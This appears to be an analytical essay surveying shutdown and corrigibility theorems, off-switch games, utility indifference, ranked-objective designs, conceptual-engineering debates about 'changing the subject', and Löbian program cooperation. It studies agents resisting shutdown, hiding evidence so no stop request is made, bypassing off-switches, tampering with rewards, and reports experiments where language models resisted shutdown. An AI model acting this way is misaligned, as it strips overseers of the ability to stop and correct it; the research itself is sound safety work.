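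An AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. This removed the support for arguments that rested on the hypothesis, but didn't affect those that need only P ≠ NP. Verification in Yao's sense is still coNP-complete, but the hypothesis can no longer support the claim that it takes exponential time. If Yao's system is unsafe exactly when a list of 3-SAT conditions holds, the new 3-SAT algorithm can check the system's safety in less than exponential time.

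This may make little difference in practice, because a method that takes less than exponential time can still be far too slow. For example, a method that takes 2^√n steps would need about 10^30 steps for a problem with 10,000 variables.

Gumbau Mezquita infers from P ≠ PSPACE that some safety properties of a fixed finite system take exponential time to verify, but this premise is too weak to support the conclusion. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. If P ≠ PSPACE, the hardest of these problems can't be solved in polynomial time, but they might still be solvable in less than exponential time.

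### Would an agent resist a request to stop?

Thorstad finds similar gaps between the shutdown theorems and conclusions about catastrophe. Human survival depends on whether an agent would stop if someone asked it to when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad's "catastrophic shutdown problem" is the task of designing competent agents that would stop in that situation and wouldn't try to prevent the request. Thornley's First Theorem concerns agents that would rather stay on, but in its decision tree nobody has asked them to stop.

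Thorstad therefore adds an earlier stage to the tree:

1. A person asks the agent to shut down, or doesn't.
2. The agent updates its beliefs.
3. The agent tries to prevent the button from being pressed, leaves it alone, or tries to get it pressed.

A request to shut down can change the agent's preferences because it is evidence of danger. Suppose the agent values shutdown at 0, carrying on successfully at 10 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, carrying on is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 5 percent, carrying on is worth about −40. The agent now prefers shutdown, so under the theorem's conditions it will try to get the button pressed.

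The request also becomes part of the trajectory. An agent that cares about what people want may object to ignoring a request, even if it doesn't object to blocking a button that nobody wants to press. If it does object to ignoring the request, it violates Thornley's condition that the agent be indifferent to its own attempts at manipulation.

A defender of the shutdown argument can reply that the agent in the example agrees with people that a catastrophe would be terrible. An agent that cares only about paperclips might not consider it bad. It would learn from the shutdown request that people were alarmed, but not that continuing was bad by its own standards. Thorstad answers that defenders must argue that an agent would be this indifferent, not just assume it, since an agent can be imperfectly aligned and still care enough to stop. Thorstad compares this to having a dog that doesn't always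 obey but won't eat its owner. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people have spent thousands of years breeding dogs to live with humans and can usually overpower them.

The enriched tree also doesn't cover the whole problem, because it begins with the request. It can't represent an agent that keeps people from making one, for example by hiding evidence that something has gone wrong. An agent that shares people's fear of catastrophe would want to hear their warnings, but an agent that doesn't share it has a reason to prevent them. This omission matters because Thorstad's own definition of the problem requires agents not to prevent requests.

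Existing experiments don't settle the matter. Thorstad notes that in Schlatter and colleagues' tests with the shutdown script, the models did no significant harm by carrying on with their tasks. Resistance to shutdown also disappeared in three leading models when researchers told them they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

Even an agent that strongly prefers to avoid a catastrophe may carry on if it thinks the person asking it to shut down is mistaken. In the example above, it prefers shutdown only if it puts the chance of catastrophe at about 1 percent or more. If it trusts its own judgement enough that the request raises its estimate to only 0.5 percent, carrying on is still worth about 5, and it will try to stay on.

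## Off-switch games and the new results that followed each escape

An agent that trusts its own judgement more than that of the person who can switch it off has a reason to stay on. Since 2015, researchers have proposed several designs meant to remove this reason, and each time someone has found a premise that the design depends on.

### Making the agent indifferent

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues considered an agent with two utility functions. U_N rewards the agent's normal work and applies unless somebody presses the shutdown button, in which case U_S applies and rewards shutting down. If the agent expects more utility from one than from the other, it has a reason to tamper with the button.

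Stuart Armstrong's remedy, utility indifference, adds a correcting term to U_S that makes up the difference:

θ = E(U_N | no press) − E(U_S | press).

If q is the probability of a press, the agent's expected utility is now

(1 − q) · E(U_N | no press) + q · (E(U_S | press) + θ) = E(U_N | no press).

Since q has dropped out, the agent gains nothing from changing q alone. But under the same formula, the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. If its job is to discover facts, it won't give up a single fact to repair a broken button, and it will dismantle a working one if the parts are useful. It also has no reason to build successors that respond to the button.

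Conditioning on "no press" also gives the agent a reason to cause presses. Suppose an experiment yields ten facts half the time and none otherwise, so the agent expects five. If it arranges for somebody to press the button whenever the experiment fails, it will have found ten facts in every case where nobody presses, and the formula then gives ten instead of five. Designers can prevent this by defining θ in terms of what would have happened without a press, but the agent will still neglect the button.

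### An agent that is unsure of its goal

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for an agent with a positive reason to keep its off switch working. POST removes the agent's preferences about when it shuts down and keeps its goal the same, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* makes the agent unsure of its goal. The paper uses an assistance game, in which a person and an agent share a payoff that only the person knows, and the agent learns about the payoff from what the person does.

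The agent is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can switch itself off, which yields a payoff of 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
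- Deferring to someone who always chooses correctly yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is better by 4, the expected harm that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's choice gives the agent information about its goal. The agent therefore treats a person at the switch differently from lightning, which would turn it off just as often when the action was good as when it was bad.

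Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε. Deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε,

which falls to 2 at ε = 0.4. Above that error rate, the agent does better by bypassing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard this as always bad. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off-switch.

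If the agent thinks the action is good with some other probability p above one half, the break-even error rate is 1 − p. An agent that is 99 percent sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time, and one that is certain will defer only to someone who never errs. So the agent has less reason to defer as it learns what people want. The website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

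Designers could keep the agent less confident than the evidence warrants, but it may then defer when acting would be better. Suppose the action is good 99 percent of the time, the person errs 10 percent of the time, and the designers make the agent believe the action is good only 60 percent of the time. The agent will defer and earn 8.9 on average, when acting would have earned 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this kind of loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from.

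They also point out that the person is the agent's only source of information in their game. If the agent could disable the switch and then run its own test with a 10 percent error rate, its expected payoff would be 5, compared with 4 for deferring to a person with a 20 percent error rate.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to agents with any beliefs and people with any kind of irrationality. Deferring to someone who always chose wrongly would be worth −4, so the agent would never do it.

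### Three premises of the off-switch game

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey challenged the premise that designers have given the agent a correct model of what people might want. Suppose an action would delete someone's family photos, which is worth −10 to them, but every goal on the agent's list of possibilities makes the deletion worth at least 8. The agent is sure that the action is good. If it thinks people ever make mistakes, it will treat an attempt to switch it off as a mistake and go ahead. More evidence won't help, because the person's real goal isn't on the list, and Bayesian updating never raises a probability that starts at zero.

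The game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one of their examples, someone wants to delete files with an agent's help. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether it has legacy or modern code for the job. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the payoffs below, and not running it yields 0.

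| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. The overall average is then 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best agent therefore sometimes acts without consulting a perfectly rational person who shares its goal.

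Giving the person more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the full version number, the agent asks about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

In the first example, the agent could report which code it has. The person would then agree in exactly the two good cases, for an average of 2, and the agent could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the agent can pass on everything it has observed. If it can pass on only part of that, adding one more possible message can, in some games, turn an agent that always asks into one that almost never does.

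In all these examples, people are better off when the agent bypasses them, so they lose only control. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. If so, an agent that bypasses people to raise the payoff may make them worse off, a danger Carey also described.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) challenges two further premises: that the agent values learning and that it is certain to learn people's actual preferences. If the second premise fails, the person's choice is an imperfect guide, much as it is when the error rate in the running example is positive.

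The first premise may be surprising, because free information is harmless to an ordinary expected utility maximizer. But it can harm other agents. Suppose an action is worth 12 if a fair coin landed heads and −10 if it landed tails, so its expected value is 1. Before acting, the agent can ask whether the coin matches a second coin, whose bias is completely unknown to it. After either answer, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent acts only when every probability in that range favours acting, it will do nothing and get 0. It can foresee this, so it would rather not ask.

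### Incomparable options and infinite priorities

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) try to repair the assistance game. In their version, the person first sends the agent a set of choices, which the agent uses to estimate the person's utilities. In 1,000 simulated games with people who sometimes chose wrongly, an agent that relied on a single best estimate never deferred, while agents that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

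Theorists then allowed people to have incomplete preferences. Someone who cares about both honesty and kindness may find two answers incomparable. People who rate language models usually have to pick one anyway, and they may choose differently on different days. An agent that assumes complete preferences will mistake this inconsistency for error. In the running example, if the agent estimated the error rate at 0.45, it would bypass a person who had made no mistakes.

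The proposed solution is to let people say they can't compare two options, and to have the agent learn several utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no other option then dominates deferring to a rational person. But this doesn't prove that the agent will defer, because the agent may be unable to compare deferring with acting. They say that in such cases the agent remains undecided and does nothing.

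For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues let the agent's utility depend on what the person has ordered. Following an order to stop or carry on adds a bonus γ to the value of the task. Enough work can outweigh any finite γ. If each task is worth up to 10, a bonus of 25 makes the agent stop when two tasks remain, but not when three do. An infinite bonus would make all tasks look equally good. They therefore use a lexicographic utility, which compares options first by whether they follow the order, and by the value of the task only if they tie. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of the lower good can make up for a loss of the higher one.

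Current language models don't seem to have such a ranking. Benavoli and colleagues note that in the shutdown-script experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to take priority over the user's.

Strict priorities can also rule out too much, since an agent that put "do not kill" first might refuse to drive. Benavoli and colleagues think obeying a shutdown order is easier to put first because it is clear what the order requires.

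But their model takes the order as given and ranks only what the agent does afterwards, so the incentive in Thornley's First Theorem reappears. Suppose the agent will find two facts if someone orders it to stop and five if nobody does. It follows its orders either way, so the two outcomes tie on obedience, which is compared first, and the agent prefers the one with five facts. It will therefore obey an order to stop, but it has a reason to prevent anyone from giving one.

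### Five ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) begins with another impossibility result, about agents that maximize a discounted sum of rewards. It applies to worlds with three features: a shutdown action that ends all reward, some catastrophic states that the designers have mistakenly rewarded, and an action that replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one. Such an agent will tamper with its rewards whenever it can and avoid shutdown whenever it expects more reward from continuing, and no reward function prevents this in all such worlds.

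Nayebi's escape is to give the agent five objectives, in descending order of weight:

1. It waits for approval before acting.
2. It keeps the off-switch working.
3. It says only true things.
4. It avoids side effects that are hard to reverse.
5. It does its task well.

The first theorem shows that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the agent always waits. For example, let the weights be 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1, and let the task be worth between −10 and 10. Waiting adds 43 for the first objective, so the total is at least 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10. Acting without approval subtracts 43, so the total is at most −43 + 22 + 10 = −11.

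This agent defers no matter how confident it is or how often the person makes mistakes, because it values waiting for its own sake. In the file-deletion example, it would report which code it has, so always asking would have no downside. In general, it makes whichever true statement it expects to be best for its task. If the designers have specified the task badly, the agent might mislead people by leaving things out, unless the fourth objective happens to penalise this.

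The weighted total is still a single number, so Nayebi's own argument about tampering applies to it too. The agent escapes the impossibility result because the game in the theorem has no action that replaces the agent's rewards.

Nayebi also proves that an agent can be safe to correct without being beneficial. Suppose a task is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything. An obedient agent then does harm by carrying out the task. In a single round, the results are good on average if the person reliably stops harmful actions and shutting down is harmless on average.

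### Longer tasks and successors

The guarantees are much weaker over many rounds. Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something hard to reverse. The bound is proportional to the errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning, multiplied by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1),

where T is the number of rounds and γ is now the discount factor, the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. The proof also requires the safety gaps to outweigh everything the agent could gain later. Unless designers limit the rewards in some other way, this means that γ must be below 1/3. At γ = 0.3, the multiplier for ten rounds is more than 70,000, so the bound is useless unless the errors are minute. An agent with γ = 0.3 is also too impatient for any long project, since it values a reward two rounds away at 9 percent of an immediate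 one.

Nayebi suggests clipping rewards for more patient agents. But clipping every round's reward to the same range can't work when the discount factor γ is one half or more. If rewards lie between −M and M, a safety gap can be at most 2M, while the possible later gain is 2Mγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2M for those values of γ.

Two other results for many rounds establish very little. One bounds the chance that people's gradual loss of control, measured from 0 to 1, passes a level λ even if the agent never breaks the rules. This bound is exp(−λ²/2T), which is never below 60 percent. The other guarantees that people benefit overall, but only if every safe round yields the most that the task could ever yield.

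Nayebi's agent must also copy its five objectives into any successor it builds. If an attacker could have changed those objectives, people would need to check the altered agent. A reduction from the halting problem shows that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules.

Nayebi therefore restricts the question to a fixed number of steps, which a computer can simulate. The proposed test runs the system many times and passes it if the measured rate of violations is below one in four. A system that broke the rules in 10 percent of runs would usually pass, so the test is a useful audit but doesn't guarantee the zero risk that the definition requires.

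### When a chain of results makes progress

An escape followed by a new impossibility result may still be progress, because the new result might need stronger premises than the old one, cover fewer agents, or leave a smaller loss. In Christiano and colleagues' work on self-trust, for example, the remaining error is infinitesimal.

The off-switch game narrowed the range of agents that have an incentive to bypass the switch. Soares and colleagues' result applied to agents with a fixed goal, regardless of who was at the switch. In the running example, an agent has this incentive only if the person's error rate exceeds the agent's own chance of being wrong. But an agent that starts without the incentive can acquire it as it learns and becomes less likely to be wrong, so part of the gain is temporary.

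When judging how widely a result applies, it is more useful to count the agents people are likely to build than all the agents one could imagine. Carey assumes that designers have left something out of the agent's model of human goals, which is probably true of every real system. His result therefore undoes much of the progress made with the off-switch game.

Designers can measure the loss that remains under Garber and colleagues' result. In the file-deletion example, making the agent always ask leads to a loss of 0.75 if it can't say which code it has, and no loss if it can. A company could decide to accept that loss to keep control.

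Benavoli and colleagues' ranking solves the problem of obeying an order, but an agent that can influence the order is in much the same position as Soares and colleagues' original agent. Nayebi's second and third objectives address some of that influence, and the single-round theorem is an advance because it no longer depends on the agent's doubts about its goal. Over many rounds, however, the proof requires the agent to be impatient, which leads to the same tradeoff between usefulness and safety that Thornley found in impatient agents.

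## Telling an escape from a change of subject

Each off-switch design gave something up, and it isn't always obvious whether the result is still what people wanted. Suppose the designers in the toy case redefine a competent agent as one that never prefers fewer facts to more. An agent that is indifferent between finding four facts, finding five and shutting down early now counts as competent. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and the contradiction is gone. But the designers have no use for an agent that doesn't care how many facts it finds.

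Anyone can get around any theorem by redefining one of its terms, because a proof about one property doesn't cover a different property with the same name. But some redefinitions are improvements, and philosophers have long argued about how to tell which ones are.

### Carnap's method and Strawson's objection

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap wanted the new concept to be exact, simple, similar enough to the old one to keep its intended uses, and fruitful, for example in stating scientific laws. The new concept needn't apply to exactly the same things as the old one. Biologists who stopped counting whales as fish departed from ordinary usage because the new classification was more useful to them.

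Explication can also remove a contradiction. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that some plausible assumptions about evidence imply that every statement confirms every other. A simple version goes like this:

1. A statement confirms itself, so "it rained today" confirms "it rained today".
2. Evidence that confirms a statement also confirms any stronger statement that implies it. So the rain confirms "it rained today and the moon is made of cheese".
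3. Evidence that confirms a statement also confirms whatever follows from it. So the rain confirms "the moon is made of cheese".

Carnap pointed out that "confirms" can mean either "makes probable" or "makes more probable than before". The rain makes the combined statement in step 2 more probable than before, but still very improbable. Step 3 is correct only under the first meaning. Separating the two meanings blocks the argument, and scientists still have an exact concept for each thing they meant by the word.

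In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving a philosophical problem about the everyday concept. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, reconstructs the objection with an example. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and there is no reason to think only one of them is wrong, so the plate seems to be neither. If we talk about temperature instead, one of them is mistaken and the puzzle disappears. But we still don't know where the original argument went wrong, or why it seemed convincing.

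Carnap answered the charge of changing the subject by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife. He said nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a finer instrument of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, whom Pinder quotes, replied that the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife. Off-switch designers are mostly in the bacteriologist's position, since they want a machine that stops, not an analysis of the word "shutdownable". They can replace the concept as long as they would have wanted the resulting machine anyway.

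Pinder suggests checking whether the puzzle can be rebuilt with the new concept. One example is the argument that you don't know you are sitting in a chair, because your experience could be a vivid dream. If "know" is redefined as "believe as a result of a reliable process", the argument can't be rebuilt, and its appeal remains unexplained. If "know" is redefined as "know by the standards of the present conversation", each step can still seem right, and the mistake is changing the standards halfway through. The second definition therefore offers a possible solution to the original puzzle, while the first only avoids it.

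### Keeping the same purpose

Many philosophers now answer Strawson by saying that a new concept continues the old subject if it serves the same function. Belleri, in *'You're changing the subject'*, objects that we can describe a concept's function broadly or narrowly. On a broad description, the concept of marriage serves to pick out unions in which two adults take on duties of mutual care, so including same-sex couples did not change the subject. On a narrow description, its function until the late twentieth century was to pick out such unions within a patriarchal system that recognised only heterosexual ones, and that function has changed. Both descriptions are legitimate, so appealing to function does not settle whether the subject has changed.

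*Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond* (McPherson and Plunkett 2021) holds that whether the subject has changed depends on the context. It lists several kinds of continuity, such as whether people still understand each other and whether they can still talk about what mattered to them before. Each is a matter of degree, and how much each one counts depends on the interests of the people in the conversation. This seems right for agents too, since a property such as competence matters because of what people want to do with the agent, and they may want different things.

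### Three questions to ask of an escape

These debates suggest a test for an escape that replaces or drops a property:

- **Purpose:** does the new property still give people what they wanted the old one for?
- **Restoration:** if the old property goes back in and the rest of the proposal stays the same, does the contradiction return?
- **Value:** was the abandoned premise idle, or did it carry the value of the agent?

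If restoring the old property brings the contradiction back, the escape depends on the replacement, which is acceptable only if it serves the original purpose. If the contradiction doesn't return, the escape works for some other reason and the replacement was unnecessary.

The redefinition of competence at the start of this section does badly on all three questions. The contradiction returns as soon as the designers again require the agent to prefer five facts to four, and that preference was their whole reason for building it. By contrast, physicists did not need symmetries to have the particular mathematical structure that Coleman and Mandula assumed in their theorem.

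Premises about agents often describe properties we want an agent to have. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that two premises of Thornley's shutdown theorems, patience and the ability to discriminate among options, are part of what makes an agent useful, so an escape that drops either one removes some of the reason for having the agent.

### Usefulness at a given length

Cullen and colleagues base their measure of usefulness only on the coins available in the trajectory-length the agent chose. But, as Thorstad notes, they recognise that the expected number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "usefulness".

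If designers restore the ordinary meaning, the conflict returns. The agent would have to prefer a long trajectory with 99 coins to a short one with one coin, so it would have a preference about when it shuts down. Allowing gaps elsewhere in its preferences wouldn't help.

But Thornley's theorems use "useful" in a technical sense rather than the ordinary one. Usefulness in this sense requires only preferences between trajectories of the same length, and an agent trained for POST can keep all of those preferences. Defenders of POST can add that it is inconsistent to want a neutral agent and also ask it to prefer longer trajectories.

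Whether the new measure serves the old purpose depends on the job. If an agent sorts letters until someone tells it to stop, its user mainly cares how well it sorts in the time it has. But much of a hospital monitor's value comes from staying on. A neutral monitor wouldn't spend even a second warning a cleaner who was about to switch it off by mistake, unless its designers had given it some other reason to.

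POST therefore escapes the theorems, but for agents like the monitor it solves an easier problem than the one people meant when they asked for competence.

### Probability in place of truth

Christiano and colleagues replaced the truth predicate with probabilities that an agent can describe to within any margin of error, however small. This escape also depends on the replacement, because the contradiction returns if the probabilities can only be 0 or 1, as with truth and falsehood.

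The new theory does well by Pinder's standard. It assigns probabilities to its counterparts of the liar sentence, and it explains that the trouble arises because no agent of this kind can know all its own probabilities exactly. Losing this exactness matters little, because hardly any decision depends on a difference smaller than every positive fraction.

However, people also use truth to generalise. "Everything my successor proves is true" covers infinitely many statements at once, and an agent needs something like it to trust conclusions it hasn't checked. The new theory doesn't provide this kind of general certainty. Logical induction later supplied some of the missing trust, but only in the long run.

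So this is an escape for an agent that needs to describe its own beliefs, but only a start for one that must decide whether to trust a successor, which was the researchers' main concern. A philosopher who wants to know whether "this sentence is not true" is true learns something about probability instead. Tarski's own definition of truth might also disappoint that philosopher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the definition as an explication, after which the liar sentence may not be a well-formed sentence.

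### Stopping only before a catastrophe

The shutdown problem has become narrower over time. According to Thorstad, Soares and colleagues originally asked for an agent that tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops. Thornley concentrates on the shutdown button, and Thorstad's version covers only existential catastrophes.

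Thorstad has a good reason for this, because the shutdown problem entered the debate about existential risk as a reply to the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine. Only the dangerous cases matter for judging that reply. On this view, the people who infer a risk of extinction from a theorem about shutdown buttons in general have changed the subject.

Engineers want an off-switch for smaller problems too. Thornley's defence of POST depends on being able to stop and retrain an agent that steals money, even though the theft isn't an existential catastrophe. An agent that meets only the narrow requirement might also ignore a shutdown drill, so nobody could safely test whether it would stop in an emergency. And people may want to stop a machine because they can't tell how much harm it is about to do.

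Thorstad's further suggestion, that agents may care enough about human preferences to stop when warned, blocks the theorem. The narrower requirement doesn't block it by itself, since an agent that cares only about paperclips could still resist shutdown. If designers restore the broader requirement, even an agent that shares people's fear of catastrophe may resist shutdown on an ordinary day.

Thorstad also drops the premise that bans the agent from causing shutdown requests. The ban matters for a proposal by Conitzer, described in *The Law of Stop*, to build an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but it might do something alarming to make people press the button.

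Thorstad's version is the right one for judging whether the theorems support fears of extinction. It is a weaker goal when used as a specification for a machine, and designers who adopt it should say that it is weaker.

### A policy in place of preferences

Designers can describe the agent in the toy case by its policy and say that they only ever wanted it to stop when asked and otherwise find facts. They never needed it to rank trajectories. Some utility function always fits the policy, so describing the agent by its preferences again brings back the contradiction only if its ranking of trajectories has to depend on the number of facts found and not on how the agent found them or what happened to the button.

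A critic can answer that the policy just restates the wish. "Always make the best move" describes perfect chess but doesn't help anyone write a chess program. Programmers usually get good play by having the program compare positions. Similarly, an agent may need to compare outcomes to find facts in situations that its designers didn't foresee. If so, the agent's usefulness depends on preferences that the designers left out of their description, and the finished agent will still have those preferences.

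A thermostat does not need the premise, because a short list of rules covers every situation it will face. Whether a capable agent needs it depends on whether training can produce a disposition to stop that works alongside whatever the agent uses to plan and holds in unfamiliar situations. In experiments with language models, trained dispositions have carried over to some new situations but not others, so it is still unclear whether this escape works.

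### When the theorem made the wish precise

A change of subject is hardest to detect when the original requirement was vague. "Pursue its goals competently" could mean doing well in whatever time the agent has, or achieving as much as possible overall. Before Thornley's theorems, few people had reason to choose between these. A theorist has to define competence precisely to prove anything about it, so the theorem already relies on one definition, and an escape from it may simply offer another.

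Carnap recommended clarifying which use of a word is at issue before replacing it. Tarski, for instance, defined "true" as it applies to sentences, not as it applies to friends. If a theorist clarifies a wish and proves it impossible in the same paper, readers may accept the clarification only because the proof is correct. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, argues that greater precision doesn't generally give people a reason to adopt a new concept, and that one has to look at what the concept does for them. This applies equally to the definition in the theorem and the definition used to escape it.

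Belleri's standoff can then arise between the two definitions. One way to make progress is to ask the people who will use the agent about a case where the definitions give different results, such as the choice between one coin and 99. If users would accept an average of 50 coins in exchange for a reliable off-switch, the narrower meaning of competence is enough for them. Otherwise, they need the broader one.

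Some users will have no settled answer. There may then be no fact about which definition matches their original wish, and they have to decide what they want now. They will probably decide better before they know which definition a theorem rules out, because afterwards they can easily believe that they only ever wanted what turned out to be possible.

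## Turning the mechanism of a result into a tool

Theorists usually try to get around an impossibility result, but they can also accept it and reuse the step that makes its proof work. The best-known example uses Löb's theorem, which makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor's proofs but also lets two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where game theorists expect them to betray each other.

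### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. With typical payoffs, the first player gets:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| First player defects | 3 | 1 |

The second player's payoffs mirror these. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does. If they play only once and care only about points, both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

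Now suppose each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself forms such an equilibrium with its copy, because a player who switched to a defecting program would get 1 instead of 2. But if somebody adds a comment to one copy's code, both programs defect.

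### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Since Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This outcome is harder to predict, because each program seems to be waiting for the other. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen in a version of this case. All of them either guessed that both programs would defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

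Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. As before, □A means that Peano arithmetic proves A.

1. By the programs' code, □B → A and □A → B. Peano arithmetic can prove this by examining the code.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
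4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves A ∧ B.

Each program finds its half of this proof and cooperates. The argument doesn't require the programs to be identical, so it also works if one is written in Python and the other in C++.

Löb's theorem applies only when the system can prove that the statement is true if it is provable. An agent needs this guarantee to trust its successor but can't get it, because whether an action is safe doesn't depend on whether anyone has proved it safe. Step 3 follows from FairBot's code, which makes its action depend on a proof.

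The same mechanism can produce defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, although CUPOD sounds more trusting than FairBot. A proof that they will both defect would make them do so, and by Löb's theorem this means that such a proof exists. A designer who uses the theorem therefore has to choose carefully which prediction to make self-fulfilling.

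### A more selective agent

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 points when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues object to this, though some people may find it admirable, because many things that don't respond to what we do could count as unconditional cooperators. For example, a cold virus "cooperates" by not making its host sicker, but people don't repay it by infecting their friends.

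They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

The second test needs a slightly stronger proof system. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires knowing that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so PrudentBot runs the second test in Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

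Barasz and colleagues also prove that a program of this type can't do the same job by checking only whether its opponent cooperates with it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it. An unconditional cooperator does too, so the program can't distinguish the two.

Nor does any program do best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X.

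### Proofs of limited length

The original FairBot searches through infinitely many possible proofs, so no computer could run it. Critch's version, FairBot_k, considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. The limit complicates the argument because each step of Löb's proof makes the proofs longer, and the resulting proof might exceed k characters.

Critch solves this with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

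"Fast enough" means only that f must grow faster than, roughly, the logarithm of k. The proof of p(k) has to mention k, but its length otherwise hardly depends on k. When k rises from a million to a billion, it becomes only about ten binary digits longer, while FairBot_k's limit becomes a thousand times larger. Once the limits are large enough, the proof fits within them and two FairBots cooperate. Critch extends this to different programs with different limits, as long as each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

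A program with a small limit on proof length may fail to prove even obvious facts. Critch and colleagues point out that when CUPOD is limited to proofs of ten characters, it cooperates with an unconditional defector, because no proof of the defection is that short.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks the bounded theorem and FairBot_k's cooperation with itself in the proof assistant Lean. The formalisation runs to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models. It also corrected a mistake about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". This program defects against everyone, whereas Critch and colleagues had thought it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. A proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, because the "if" part would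 be false, and the program would therefore defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the program does defect.

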